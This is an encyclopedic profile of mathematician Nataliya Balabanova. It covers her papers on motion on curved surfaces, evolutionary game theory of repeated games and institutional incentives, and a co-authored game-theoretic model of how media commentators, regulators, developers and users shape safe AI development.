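# Nataliya Balabanova: mathematician and researcher in evolutionary game theory and AI governance

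## Career, research posts and field

Nataliya Balabanova is a mathematician and postdoctoral researcher at the University of Birmingham in England. Balabanova's first papers are in classical mechanics, the study of how bodies move under forces. The later ones are in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members copy more successful strategies. Since 2025, Balabanova has also co-written papers that apply this theory to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to what would give companies an incentive to build safe systems. One of these papers has eighteen authors, so its conclusions should be attributed to the group rather than to Balabanova personally.

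*Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2026), a January preprint on repeated games, gives Balabanova's address as Birmingham's School of Mathematics. Manh Hong Duong, the second author, leads the group in which Balabanova works, and an April 2026 copy of Duong's web page *Group* lists Balabanova among the current postdocs. No later source shows that Balabanova has moved.

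### From Manchester to Birmingham

Balabanova's documented career starts at the University of Manchester in early 2021. *Two-body Problem on a Sphere* (Balabanova and Montaldi, 2021), a study of charged particles moving on a sphere in a magnetic field, gives a Manchester address for both authors. The journal received the paper on 1 February 2021 and accepted it in May. The last page of the preprint, which has the running title *The Magnetic 2-Body Problem on the Sphere*, lists a Manchester e-mail address for Balabanova in the Department of Mathematics.

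The Manchester address doesn't show what position Balabanova held, since a doctoral student, a research assistant and a postdoc would all list the same one. A Manchester doctorate would fit the dates, but no thesis record has been found. No source gives the university, subject or year of Balabanova's first degree, or shows that Balabanova studied at Birmingham.

Balabanova has no known employer for the roughly two years between the Manchester paper and the first Birmingham post, but several pieces of research date from that period. Montaldi (2021) presented joint work with Balabanova on idealised whirlpools in *Point vortices on non-orientable surfaces*, a talk for an online workshop in June. Two companion papers on the subject followed in February 2022: Balabanova and Montaldi's *A Hamiltonian approach for point vortices on non-orientable surfaces I* (2022) and Balabanova's *A Hamiltonian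 approach for point vortices on non-orientable surfaces II* (2022). Arsie and Balabanova's *Collision trajectories and regularisation of two-body problem on $S^2$* (2022), a paper on colliding bodies, appeared in August 2022. Alessandro Arsie is a mathematician at the University of Toledo in Ohio, but the joint paper is no evidence that Balabanova held a post there.

Balabanova's career is much better documented from June 2023, because Duong keeps a dated list of the group's members. The list, on *Group*, has two entries for Balabanova. The first post ran from June 2023 to June 2024, and Duong's New Investigator Award funded it. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gives these awards to academics who have not yet led a large project. The second post began in July 2024 and has no listed end date. An EPSRC standard grant funds it, and Duong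 shares the mentoring with The Anh Han, who works on evolutionary game theory at Teesside University.

There is no record of why Balabanova changed fields, and publication dates show only roughly when it happened. The paper with Arsie is from August 2022. In 2024, Balabanova and two colleagues wrote a paper about repeated games, and the same three people built on it in their January 2026 preprint.

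### Evolutionary game theory

Balabanova now works on a project in evolutionary game theory. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the field in 1973, according to Teesside University's description of the project, *EPSRC standard grant "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty"*. They applied John von Neumann's earlier theory of games to Darwin's account of evolution. A game is any situation in which how well one player does depends on what the others do. A strategy is a player's way of acting, and a payoff is a number that measures how well the player does in one play.

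Evolutionary game theory can model players who don't reason, whereas players in classical game theory reason their way to a best choice. Animals inherit their strategies, and the animals that do well leave more offspring. Models of people and firms usually assume imitation, in which a player occasionally looks at another and copies the other's strategy if the other is doing better.

Take two strategies. To cooperate is to take a costly action that helps others, and to defect is to take the cheaper action that does not. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators in a very large population, and let $f_C$ and $f_D$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Suppose that members of the population meet at random and compare payoffs. If both use the same strategy, nothing changes. The chance that they differ is proportional to $x(1-x)$. When they do differ, the one who earned less tends to switch,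 and the wider the gap, the likelier the switch. Multiplying the two factors gives the replicator equation for two strategies:

$$x' = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$$

Here $x'$ is the rate at which the share of cooperators changes. Song and colleagues start from a more general version of the equation that allows any number of strategies. In it, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average payoff. With two strategies, the average is $x f_C + (1-x) f_D$. Subtracting this from $f_C$ leaves $(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$, so the general version reduces to the equation above.

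Now some numbers. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player who meets random partners receives 3 from the share $x$ who cooperate, whatever the player does. So $f_D = 3x$ and $f_C = 3x - 1$, which makes $f_C - f_D = -1$ at every $x$. The replicator equation becomes $x' = -x(1-x)$. When half the population cooperates, $x = 0.5$ and the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. At $x = 0.9$ or $x = 0.1$ it falls at only 0.09, because players can learn only in mixed pairs and there are fewer of them. The fall never reverses. A population that starts at one half has fewer than 5% cooperators after three units of time.

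An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes. The equation allows three kinds: everybody defects ($x = 0$), everybody cooperates ($x = 1$), or both strategies are present and earn the same. The third can't occur in this game because the two strategies never earn the same. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Universal cooperation is unstable because, if 1% of the population are defectors, $x$ starts at 0.99 and keeps falling. Universal defection is stable because a 1% minority of cooperators disappears.

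The average payoff in the whole population is $2x$, so it falls from 2 when everybody cooperates to 0 when everybody defects. Each person who switches to defection copies a strategy that earns 1 more at that moment, but the switch makes the population poorer. The puzzle is that cooperation should be rare by this arithmetic but isn't. Balabanova and colleagues cite vampire bats, which give blood to starving members of their group.

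So at least one assumption has to change. The calculation assumes that partners meet once, at random, and know nothing about each other. If the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, a defector can later lose what it gained. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe study this case. The calculation also assumes a single population in which everyone plays the same role, which does not fit a company facing a regulator, and it assumes that somebody knows the numbers 1 and 3.

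### The Birmingham and Teesside grants

The project behind Balabanova's second post examines that last assumption. According to Teesside University, most research in the field treats payoffs as fixed, although in practice environmental noise, incomplete information and estimation errors disturb them. The project aims to develop methods for games with uncertain payoffs, in finite and infinite populations. It applies them to social dilemmas, in which private and common interests conflict as in the example above, and to bargaining games, which raise questions of fairness and trust. The mathematics quickly becomes hard because large populations involve systems of polynomial equations with random coefficients, and finite ones involve Markov chains (processes that jump at random from state to state) with a huge number of states.

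Teesside University and the University of Birmingham each hold an EPSRC grant under the shared title "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty". Teesside's grant runs from 1 February 2024 to 28 February 2026, and Birmingham's runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 June 2027, according to the university's project page. Duong and Balabanova thank the EPSRC for grant EP/Y008561/1 in their January 2026 preprint, which ties that number to Birmingham. The Teesside grant, EP/Y00857X/1, appears in the acknowledgments of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025). If Balabanova's post depends on the Birmingham grant alone, its funding could last until mid-2027, though the contract need not end when the grant does.

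A small calculation illustrates the research. If the four payoffs in the two-by-two table are unknown, they can be modelled as independent draws from the same bell curve. Cooperating then beats defecting against a cooperator with probability 1/2, and independently beats it against a defector with probability 1/2. A mixed equilibrium exists when the two comparisons come out in opposite directions, which happens half the time. It is stable only if cooperating does better against defectors and defecting does better against cooperators, because then whichever strategy becomes rare does better and recovers. The probability of a stable mixed equilibrium is therefore 1/4, which measures how often that outcome occurs across all the games that might be the true one.

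Song and colleagues calculate how often mixed equilibria exist and are stable in games with two or three populations. If there are two populations and each plays only within itself, the probabilities for a single payoff table multiply, so both populations are mixed at an equilibrium in 1/4 of games, and that equilibrium is stable in 1/16. If members of each population play only against the other, as proposers and responders do in a bargaining game, a mixed equilibrium still exists in 1/4 of games but is never stable. The populations circle around it or drift away instead of settling there. When both kinds of encounter count, a fully mixed equilibrium exists in about 22% of games, and a quarter of those equilibria are stable.

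The 22% figure depends on which quantities are treated as random. When the three authors drew the coefficients of the replicator equations at random instead of the payoffs, it fell to 1/12, or about 8%. Several coefficients contain the same payoffs, so they are not independent, and drawing them separately ignores that connection. This seems the more useful warning for anyone who builds such models, since the shortcut looks harmless. The authors checked their formulas against a million simulated games for each setting.

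Duong and Han lead the two halves of the project. Birmingham's entry for *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2025), a survey that also sets out open problems, lists Duong as principal investigator, and Teesside's entry for the same article lists Han. *Welcome to Hong Duong's webpage* describes Duong as a Professor of Mathematics with interests in analysis, applied probability, numerical analysis and evolutionary game theory. The link with Teesside began before the grants. A 2019 University of Birmingham news item, *Mathematician pairs two seemingly unrelated theories to boost understanding*, describes how Duong, a Teesside computer scientist and a data analyst in Norway joined evolutionary game theory to the theory of random polynomials. When more than two players take part in each game, $f_C - f_D$ is a polynomial in $x$, so counting the mixed equilibria of a random game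 means counting the roots of a random polynomial between 0 and 1.

Zhao Song is the project's other postdoc. Duong lists Song in the Birmingham group from May 2024, with the same joint mentoring as Balabanova, but Song gives a Teesside address on papers, most recently in November 2026. The most likely explanation is that Teesside employs Song and Duong lists everyone on the joint project.

Han was the collaborator already working on AI. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), Han describes two lines of research: the statistics of equilibria in random games, and the evolution of safe behaviour among developers who race to build advanced AI. The paper came out in November 2023, about eight months before Han began to mentor Balabanova. Han was also the corresponding author of *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), which Duong and Song co-authored. Balabanova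 therefore probably came to AI governance through this collaboration, though none of the four has published an account of how it came about.

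## From mechanics to the mathematics of cooperation

Balabanova's mechanics papers study objects that move on curved surfaces, and the papers on cooperation study populations whose behaviour changes over time. In both fields the equations are usually too complicated to solve, so Balabanova and co-authors look for properties they can establish without a solution, such as symmetries, quantities that never change, and equilibria and their stability. Balabanova does not draw this comparison in these papers, apart from one remark about symmetry in the work on taking turns.

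### Motion on curved surfaces

In their 2021 paper, Balabanova and Montaldi studied two identical charged particles on a sphere. A magnetic field of uniform strength points straight out of the surface, as if from a magnetic pole at the sphere's centre. A single particle either stays still or moves in a circle. Two particles repel each other, and their motion is much harder to describe, so Balabanova and Montaldi looked for steady rotations, in which the particles turn about a fixed axis and stay the same distance apart. In Type I rotations the axis lies to one side of both particles, and in Type II rotations it passes midway between them. Type I rotations exist at every field strength, but Type II rotations exist only if the field is strong enough. The paper also determines which rotations are stable, and Type I rotations are more likely to be stable when the particles are far apart.

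The 2022 papers study point vortices, which are idealised whirlpools. Each vortex has a strength, a number whose sign gives the direction of spin. On a Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, a clockwise vortex looks anticlockwise after one trip around the band. The usual equations require a consistent sign, so they fail there and on the Klein bottle, a closed surface with the same property. Balabanova and Montaldi let the sign depend on a local choice of direction, then moved the calculation to a larger surface that covers the original twice. This is a cylinder for the Möbius band and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, for the Klein bottle. Two vortices on the band become four on the cylinder. The February 2022 version of the paper deals mainly with the band, while a November 2025 revision covers both surfaces.

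Arsie and Balabanova studied two identical bodies that attract each other on a sphere and may collide. The positions and momenta of two bodies on a surface take eight numbers to describe. But rotating the whole sphere doesn't change how the bodies move relative to each other, and a rotation takes three numbers to describe, so five are enough: the angle between the bodies, the momentum that goes with it, and three components of angular momentum. Using these, they proved that if the bodies collide, they do so in finite time and after circling each other only finitely many times. They also proved that the bodies never reach opposite points of the sphere, because that would take infinite energy. Some of the variables become infinite at a collision, so Arsie and Balabanova rescaled them and time to obtain equations that still work there.

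### Repeated games and memory

The one-off game in the previous section, in which defection always spreads, is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard notation, a player gets $R$ when both cooperate, $S$ for cooperating with a defector, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, and $P$ when both defect. The earlier table had $R=2$, $S=-1$, $T=3$ and $P=0$. Any prisoner's dilemma has $T>R>P>S$, so each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The standard definition also requires $2R>T+S$, so players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

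Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, let two players repeat this game forever and scored each by the average payoff per round. Christian Hilbe works at the Interdisciplinary Transformation University in Linz, Austria. Some of the paper's results hold for any payoffs, but others need "equal gains from switching", the condition $R+P=S+T$, under which switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. The donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$, always meets this condition. The earlier table shows a donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$.

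A memory-1 strategy consists of four probabilities, $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$. Each is the chance of cooperating after one of the four possible outcomes of the last round, with the player's own move written first. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is $(1,0,1,0)$. A memory-N strategy depends on the last N rounds. Each extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so the strategy has $2^{2N}$ probabilities, or 4, 16 and 64 for N = 1, 2 and 3. The average payoffs are found by treating the game as a Markov chain whose states are these histories. Its table of transition probabilities has 16 entries at N = 1, 256 at N = 2 and 4,096 at N = 3. Most earlier work with adaptive dynamics therefore stopped at one remembered round, and researchers often relied on simulation for longer memories.

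The replicator equation follows the shares of several fixed strategies. Adaptive dynamics instead follows a population in which everyone shares one strategy. A few mutants appear with a slightly different strategy, the mutant that earns most against the residents takes over, and the process starts again. If $A(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})$ is the average payoff of strategy $\mathbf{p}$ against strategy $\mathbf{q}$, the population changes according to

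$$\mathbf{p}'=\left.\frac{\partial A(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})}{\partial \mathbf{p}}\right|_{\mathbf{q}=\mathbf{p}}$$

The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose that players react only to the other's last move and cooperate with probability $p_1$ after cooperation and $p_2$ after defection. Let $r=p_1-p_2$, which measures how strongly they react. For the donation game, the formulas in the 2024 paper combine to give

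$$p_1'=\frac{p_2\,(br-c)}{(1-r)^2(1+r)},\qquad p_2'=\frac{(1-p_1)(br-c)}{(1-r)^2(1+r)}$$

Both probabilities rise if $r>c/b$ and fall if $r<c/b$. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the threshold is one third. A population that starts at $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.2$ has $r=0.7$, so it becomes more cooperative until $p_1=1$ and $p_2\approx0.22$. Its members then always return cooperation and forgive about a fifth of defections, which keeps cooperation going. A population that starts at $p_1=0.3$ and $p_2=0.2$ has $r=0.1$, so it becomes less cooperative until $p_2=0$ and $p_1\approx0.27$. Nobody then forgives a defection, and cooperation dies out.

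These end points can be found without solving the equations. The quantity $(1-p_1)^2+p_2^2$ stays constant, so the population moves along a circle around tit-for-tat, the point $(1,0)$. Conserved quantities limit where a system can go in the same way in mechanics.

### Symmetries of the repeated game

No such picture can be drawn for 16 or 64 probabilities. Balabanova and colleagues began by proving that there are exactly eight ways to label a memory-N game, including the original, so that it remains a memory-N game, however long the memory. One can choose whether to swap the names "cooperate" and "defect" for player 1, whether to swap them for player 2, and whether to swap the players themselves, which gives $2\times2\times2$ possibilities. At N = 2 there are about 21 trillion ways to reorder the 16 histories, and only these eight still give a memory-2 game. The result concerns only the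 transition probabilities, so it needs no assumption about payoffs.

Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" for both players leads to a symmetry in time. If a population can follow a path, then reversing the order of the entries in its strategy, subtracting each entry from 1 and running time backwards gives another path that a population can follow. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak had proved this for memory 1, and the 2024 paper extends it to every N.

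The proof relies on equal gains from switching. In the example, the payoffs $(R,S,T,P)$ are $(2,-1,3,0)$, and swapping the names reverses the list to $(0,3,-1,2)$. Each number in the reversed list is 2 minus the corresponding number in the original. Adding 2 to every payoff doesn't affect which mutant does best, and changing every sign makes the population move in the opposite direction. Every attracting equilibrium therefore has a repelling mirror image, so finding one also gives the other.

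Exchanging the players gives a way to split the payoff in two:

$$A(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})=\frac{A(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})+A(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})}{2}+\frac{A(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})-A(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})}{2}$$

The symmetric part is the average of the two players' payoffs, and the antisymmetric part is half the difference between them. Adaptive dynamics splits the same way for any payoffs and any N. Its symmetric part moves the population towards a higher average payoff, while its antisymmetric part favours mutants that get more than their opponents, even if both end up with lower payoffs.

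In the donation game, the symmetric part is proportional to $b-c$ and the antisymmetric part to $b+c$. In the example with $r=0.7$, the symmetric part contributes about $11.1\,p_2$ to $p_1'$ and the antisymmetric part about $-3.9\,p_2$, so cooperation grows. With $r=0.1$, the contributions are about $1.2\,p_2$ and $-2.0\,p_2$, so cooperation shrinks. The split therefore explains the threshold. Strong reactions tie the players' payoffs together, which leaves less to gain from getting ahead of the other player. The two parts depend on the same strategy, so one can't solve them separately and add the solutions.

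When $b$ is only slightly larger than $c$, the symmetric part is a small correction. The authors used this to study memory-1 players who respond only to how many of the two cooperated. They showed that such a population does not cycle, except possibly near one edge of the space of strategies, where their argument does not apply.

The antisymmetric part is easier to analyse alone. Balabanova and colleagues proved that it has at least $2^{N-1}$ conserved quantities, whatever the payoffs. Each is the difference between two probabilities, for histories in which the players acted differently in the oldest remembered round and alike in every later one. At N = 2, these are $p_{CDCC}-p_{DCCC}$ and $p_{CDDD}-p_{DCDD}$. The proof relies on counting. At N = 2, it produces seven vectors in a six-dimensional space, so a determinant must be zero.

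This simplifies the problem much less as N grows. At memory 1 there are two further conserved quantities, including the squared distance from tit-for-tat, so the three together restrict the four probabilities to a curve. At memory 2 the two guaranteed quantities only reduce the number of dimensions from 16 to 14, and at memory 3 the four guaranteed quantities reduce it from 64 to 60. In numerical tests, the distance from tit-for-tat was also no longer conserved at memory 2.

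Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of the antisymmetric part for every N, with no special conditions on the payoffs. In an endless game without discounting, a player who uses it earns the same average payoff as any opponent, so no mutant can earn more than it does. The equilibrium is unusual because, in the two-probability example, the formulas divide by zero at tit-for-tat, and the antisymmetric part moves nearby populations around it at a speed that does not fall to zero. Tit-for-tat is also not necessarily an equilibrium of the full game.

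### Taking turns

When vampire bats share blood, one gives now and the other may give later. In their January 2026 preprint, Balabanova and colleagues therefore studied players who take turns. A leader moves first in each round, and the follower knows that move before choosing. Both still remember 2N actions, but the follower remembers the leader's latest move in place of an older one.

The change removes half of the symmetries, leaving four of the original eight views, because relabelling can still swap the names of each player's two actions but can't turn a leader into a follower. The symmetry in time still holds. It needs no extra assumption here because each action has its own effect on the two players' payoffs, so equal gains from switching follow.

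At memory 1 the authors found something new. Two quantities never change, whatever the payoffs:

$$(1-p_{CC})^2+p_{DC}^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p_{CD})^2+p_{DD}^2$$

The first quantity involves the two probabilities that apply after the partner cooperates, and the second involves the two that apply after the partner defects. Each quantity confines its pair of probabilities to a circle. Two independent circles form a torus, so two angles can describe the population instead of four probabilities. These quantities are more powerful than the 2024 ones because they belong to the full dynamics, not only to the antisymmetric part. Both circles are centred on the strategy of repeating one's own last move.

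The comparison with mechanics does not extend to symmetry. On the sphere, angular momentum is conserved because the problem looks the same after any rotation. Balabanova and colleagues remark that quantities like their two also usually come from rotational symmetries, but that this system has none. They give no other explanation for the circles.

In the donation game, the equilibria with all four probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 form a two-dimensional plane, and each torus contains at most four of them. In numerical checks, every one of these equilibria repelled populations in at least one direction, so a population can't be expected to settle at a mixed strategy of this kind.

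The preprint also includes an unproven conjecture that the difference between taking turns and moving simultaneously should shrink as memory grows, because the follower's extra information is one action out of two at memory 1 but one out of twenty at memory 10. The argument assumes that every remembered action matters equally, which isn't true of all strategies. Players with long memories can still use tit-for-tat, which ignores everything except the last move. The authors report that some effects appear only in the turn-taking game at memories 1 and 2.

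Adaptive dynamics also applies outside repeated games. In *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (2024), Balabanova and Duong used it to study people who weigh their own interests against public health when deciding whether to vaccinate. They proved that the model has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, and analysed how the equilibrium's stability depends on the model's parameters.

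### Rewards and punishments

Repeated play can sustain cooperation, and so can an institution that pays or fines people. Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) returned to the replicator equation to study such institutions in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and everyone receives an equal share, including those who gave nothing. Suppose five people play, a contribution costs 1 and the pot triples. Each contribution then returns only 3/5 to the person who made it, although the group as a whole gains 2.

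The authors added two kinds of mutation to the replicator equation. Players sometimes make mistakes when copying a strategy, with probability $\varepsilon$, and they sometimes switch for no reason, at a rate $\mu$. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, the equation becomes

$$x'=x(1-x)(f_C-f_D)+\varepsilon\left[(1-x)f_D-xf_C\right]-\mu(2x-1)$$

The last term pushes the population towards an even split, because random switching moves more people out of the larger group. Without mutation or incentives, cooperation dies out. With both kinds of mutation, there is one stable equilibrium, in which cooperators are always a minority. In the five-player example with $\mu=0.1$ and no copying errors, they make up about 19% of the population.

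The institution has a fixed budget per person. It spends part of the budget on rewards, which the cooperators in a group share equally, and the rest on punishments, which fall equally on the defectors. With a budget of 0.5 per person, the institution has 2.5 to spend on a group of five. If four members cooperate, spending it all on rewards gives each of them 0.625, while spending it all on punishment takes 2.5 from the single defector. In the example, the equilibrium share of cooperators rises from 19% to about 75% if the whole budget goes to rewards, and to about 95% if it goes to punishment.

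Balabanova and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If the budget is large enough, there is a stable equilibrium in which cooperators are the majority. Their share rises with the budget, falls as either kind of mutation becomes more common, and is higher under punishment than under reward. Mutation therefore raises the share of cooperators when they are a minority and lowers it when they are a majority.

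The authors also proved that the model never has more than four equilibria. The equilibria are solutions of a polynomial equation whose degree is one more than the group size, so a group of nine could in principle have ten, but symmetries in the polynomial limit the number to four. When the authors drew the parameters at random, the great majority of cases had one or two equilibria. When there are two, the lower one is unstable, and cooperation grows only if it starts above that level.

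The advantage of punishment depends on what one measures. The theorem compares shares of cooperators, whereas an earlier study reviewed in the paper compared average payoffs and found that reward works best and that punishment should be avoided when mistakes are common. Strong punishment can also make defectors' payoffs negative, and the equation's copying-error term can then push the share of cooperators below zero, which is impossible. Results about populations with very few cooperators therefore need caution.

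The model has one population and two strategies. In their outlook, the authors say they want to extend the analysis to several populations and give AI governance as a reason. One of the models they cite has four populations: regulators, developers, users, and a "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders.

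## A model of media, regulators, AI developers and users

The four-population model comes from *Media and responsible AI governance*, which Balabanova and colleagues released as a preprint on 12 March 2025. It examines whether published information about AI products can partly replace regulation, and what would motivate anyone to collect that information. If media commentators investigate developers before advising users, safe development can last even when regulators do nothing. If they investigate regulators instead, safe development also requires low enough regulatory costs and large enough fines.

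### The workshop and the eighteen authors

The preprint came out of a three-day workshop at Teesside University, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The funding dates from December 2023, according to Teesside University's *Future of Life Institute grant "AI Governance Modelling Workshop"*. Teesside University (2025) lists the preprint's eighteen authors as the workshop's participants, and the preprint is dated the workshop's last day.

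Balabanova is listed first, but the names are in alphabetical order apart from one pair of similar surnames, so the position does not show that Balabanova led the work. Han was the corresponding author. No available record states who did which part. Balabanova stayed involved with the group, since Teesside University (2026) lists Balabanova among the participants in the next workshop, in March 2026.

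*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted Balabanova and colleagues' paper on 29 April 2026 and published it online the next day. The title and abstract match the preprint's, so the main conclusions probably didn't change. But equations or numerical results could have been corrected without changing the abstract, and the preprint needed at least one correction.

### The question left by the three-group model

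An earlier workshop in March 2024 had produced a model without media. Teesside University (2024) lists eleven participants, not including Balabanova. The same eleven people wrote *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), which models users who choose whether to adopt AI, developers who choose whether to build safely, and regulators who choose whether to regulate effectively.

In the basic version, regulators never have a reason to do their job. Effective regulation costs a regulator $c_R$, plus a further $v$ for each unsafe developer it punishes. Regulators receive funding $b_R$ when users adopt AI, but users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, so the funding comes either way. If $y$ is the share of users who adopt and $z$ the share of developers who build safely, regulating effectively changes a regulator's payoff by

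$$-c_R-y(1-z)v$$

This is always negative, however large the fine on developers. Regulators stop regulating, so nobody imposes the fine and developers stop building safely. Users then adopt unsafe AI if they still gain something from it, and otherwise adopt no AI.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators who catch unsafe developers. In some runs this led to an endless cycle in which regulation made developers safe, regulators had nobody left to catch and stopped working, and unsafe development returned. In the second, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so bad regulators lose their funding. This led to safe development and full adoption when regulation cost 0.5 and adoption gave the regulator a benefit of 4, but it failed when regulation cost 5. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), keeps both remedies.

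The second remedy assumes that users already know which regulators are good. Alalawi and colleagues suggested that academics and commentators could tell users this, and that a later model could include them as another population. The 2025 workshop took up that suggestion with a model in which good information costs money to produce, so commentators may decide it isn't worth producing.

### Four groups and their payoffs

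Each game involves one commentator, one user, one developer and one regulator. Each has two choices:

| Group | Cooperating | Defecting | Main payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentariat | Investigate before advising, at cost $c_I$ | Advise without investigating | Gains $b_I$ for correct advice, loses $c_w$ for wrong advice |
| Users | Follow the advice | Never adopt AI | $b_U$ from safe AI, $\varepsilon b_U$ from unsafe AI, 0 without AI |
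| Developers | Build safely, at cost $c_P$ | Build unsafely | $b_P$ if the user adopts, less a fine $u$ if a regulator catches unsafe work |
| Regulators | Regulate effectively, at cost $c_R$ | Do not | $b_R$ if the user adopts, plus a reward $b_{fo}$ and less a cost $v$ for punishing an unsafe developer |

The number $\varepsilon$ measures how good or bad unsafe AI is for users. In the main calculations, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $b_U$ is 4, so safe AI is worth 4 to a user and unsafe AI is worth 0.8. A negative $\varepsilon$ would mean that unsafe AI harms users. The main calculations also use $b_P=b_R=4$, $c_P=0.5$ and $u=1.5$.

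Commentators who investigate always give correct advice, while those who don't are wrong with probability $p_w$. In the main calculations $p_w$ is 0.5, which makes uninvestigated advice no better than chance. In Model I, commentators investigate developers, and correct advice is to adopt AI only from safe developers. In Model II, they investigate regulators, and correct advice is to adopt AI only if the regulator is effective, so users learn nothing directly about the product.

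Each group has its own replicator equation, because its members copy successful members of the same group. Let $x$ be the share of commentators who investigate, $y$ the share of users who follow advice, $z$ the share of safe developers and $w$ the share of effective regulators. Then $x'=x(1-x)\Delta_x$, and likewise for $y$, $z$ and $w$. Each $\Delta$ is what a member of that group gains by cooperating instead of defecting, which depends on what the other groups do.

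The formulas are shorter with a symbol for the overall chance of wrong advice, $q=(1-x)p_w$. In Model I they become

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_x&=y\,p_w(b_I+c_w)-c_I\\
\Delta_y&=b_U\left[z(1-q)+\varepsilon(1-z)q\right]\\
\Delta_z&=y\,b_P(1-2q)+y\,q\,w\,u-c_P\\
\Delta_w&=y(1-z)\,q\,(b_{fo}-v)-c_R
\end{aligned}$$

The commentariat's formula is the same in Model II, but the other three change:

$$\begin{aligned}
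\Delta_y&=b_U\left[z+\varepsilon(1-z)\right]\left[w(1-q)+(1-w)q\right]\\
\Delta_z&=y\,w(1-q)\,u-c_P\\
\Delta_w&=y\,b_R(1-2q)+y(1-z)(1-q)(b_{fo}-v)-c_R
\end{aligned}$$

The main difference between the models is in the developers' formulas. In Model I, the term with $b_P$ is the extra business that a safe developer gets from accurate advice. Model II has no such term because its users judge the regulator. Safe and unsafe developers under the same regulator therefore sell equally well, and only the fine gives a developer a reason to build safely.

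### When investigation pays

Suppose that all users follow advice. A commentator who investigates earns $b_I-c_I$. One who doesn't is right with probability $1-p_w$ and wrong with probability $p_w$, and so earns $(1-p_w)b_I-p_wc_w$ on average. Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that investigating pays when

$$c_I<p_w(b_I+c_w)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that investigation prevents an error, multiplied by what an error costs: the lost reward and the penalty.

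With $p_w=0.5$, $c_w=1$ and an investigation cost of 5, the condition is $5<0.5(b_I+1)$, so the reward for correct advice must exceed 9. With an investigation cost of 0.5, any reward above 0 is enough. The condition depends only on the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a large penalty for being wrong could replace a large reward for being right.

Investigators also need users who follow their advice. If only a share $y$ of users do, the right-hand side shrinks to $y\,p_w(b_I+c_w)$. With a cost of 0.5 and both the reward and the penalty at 1, investigating is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the advice.

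### Stable outcomes

The simplest equilibria are the sixteen states in which all members of each group make the same choice. Such a state is stable if, in each of the four groups, a lone member who switched would earn less. Stability therefore depends only on the signs of the four $\Delta$s.

In Model I, one stable state has commentators investigating, users following their advice, developers building safely and regulators doing nothing. It requires that commentators gain more from investigating than it costs them, and that safety costs developers less than a sale brings in ($c_P<b_P$). With the main parameter values, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 0 because no user will buy from it. Losing the customer costs more than the fine of 1.5 would. The cost of regulation doesn't matter because nobody regulates. An effective regulator would gain only by catching unsafe products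 that commentators had missed, and here there are none.

This is soft regulation, pressure on developers that comes from published information rather than legal penalties. If all users follow advice and regulators are idle, the main values give $\Delta_z=4x-0.5$, so developers do better by building safely once more than one in eight commentators investigate.

The preprint's written list of stable states for Model I mistakenly omits this state and instead includes one with unsafe developers and effective regulators. The second state is not stable according to the preprint's own table of stability calculations, because a regulator there would save $c_R$ by stopping.

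Model II has a stable state in which all four groups cooperate, but this state requires more conditions. As before, investigation must be worthwhile. Regulation must also cost the regulator less than it gains from adoption, $c_R<b_R$, and safety must cost the developer less than the fine, $c_P<u$. With the main values, the developer's condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1.5. The regulator gains 4 from adoption, so its condition holds when regulation costs 0.5 but fails when it costs 5.

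If investigation pays, the main values therefore lead to these outcomes:

| | Regulation costs 0.5 | Regulation costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model I** | Safe AI, users adopt it, regulators do nothing | The same |
| **Model II** | Safe AI, users adopt it, regulators regulate | Unsafe AI, users reject it, regulators do nothing |

In the last case, the commentariat accurately reports that regulators are ineffective, so users stay away, but accurate reporting can't overcome the cost of regulation. When Balabanova and colleagues solved the equations numerically, the two models behaved similarly except when the cost of investigation was low, its reward was positive and the cost of regulation was 5, which fits the table.

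If investigation isn't worthwhile, both models reach the same bad outcome under the main parameter values. Commentators guess, developers build unsafely, regulators do nothing, and users adopt unsafe AI about half the time.

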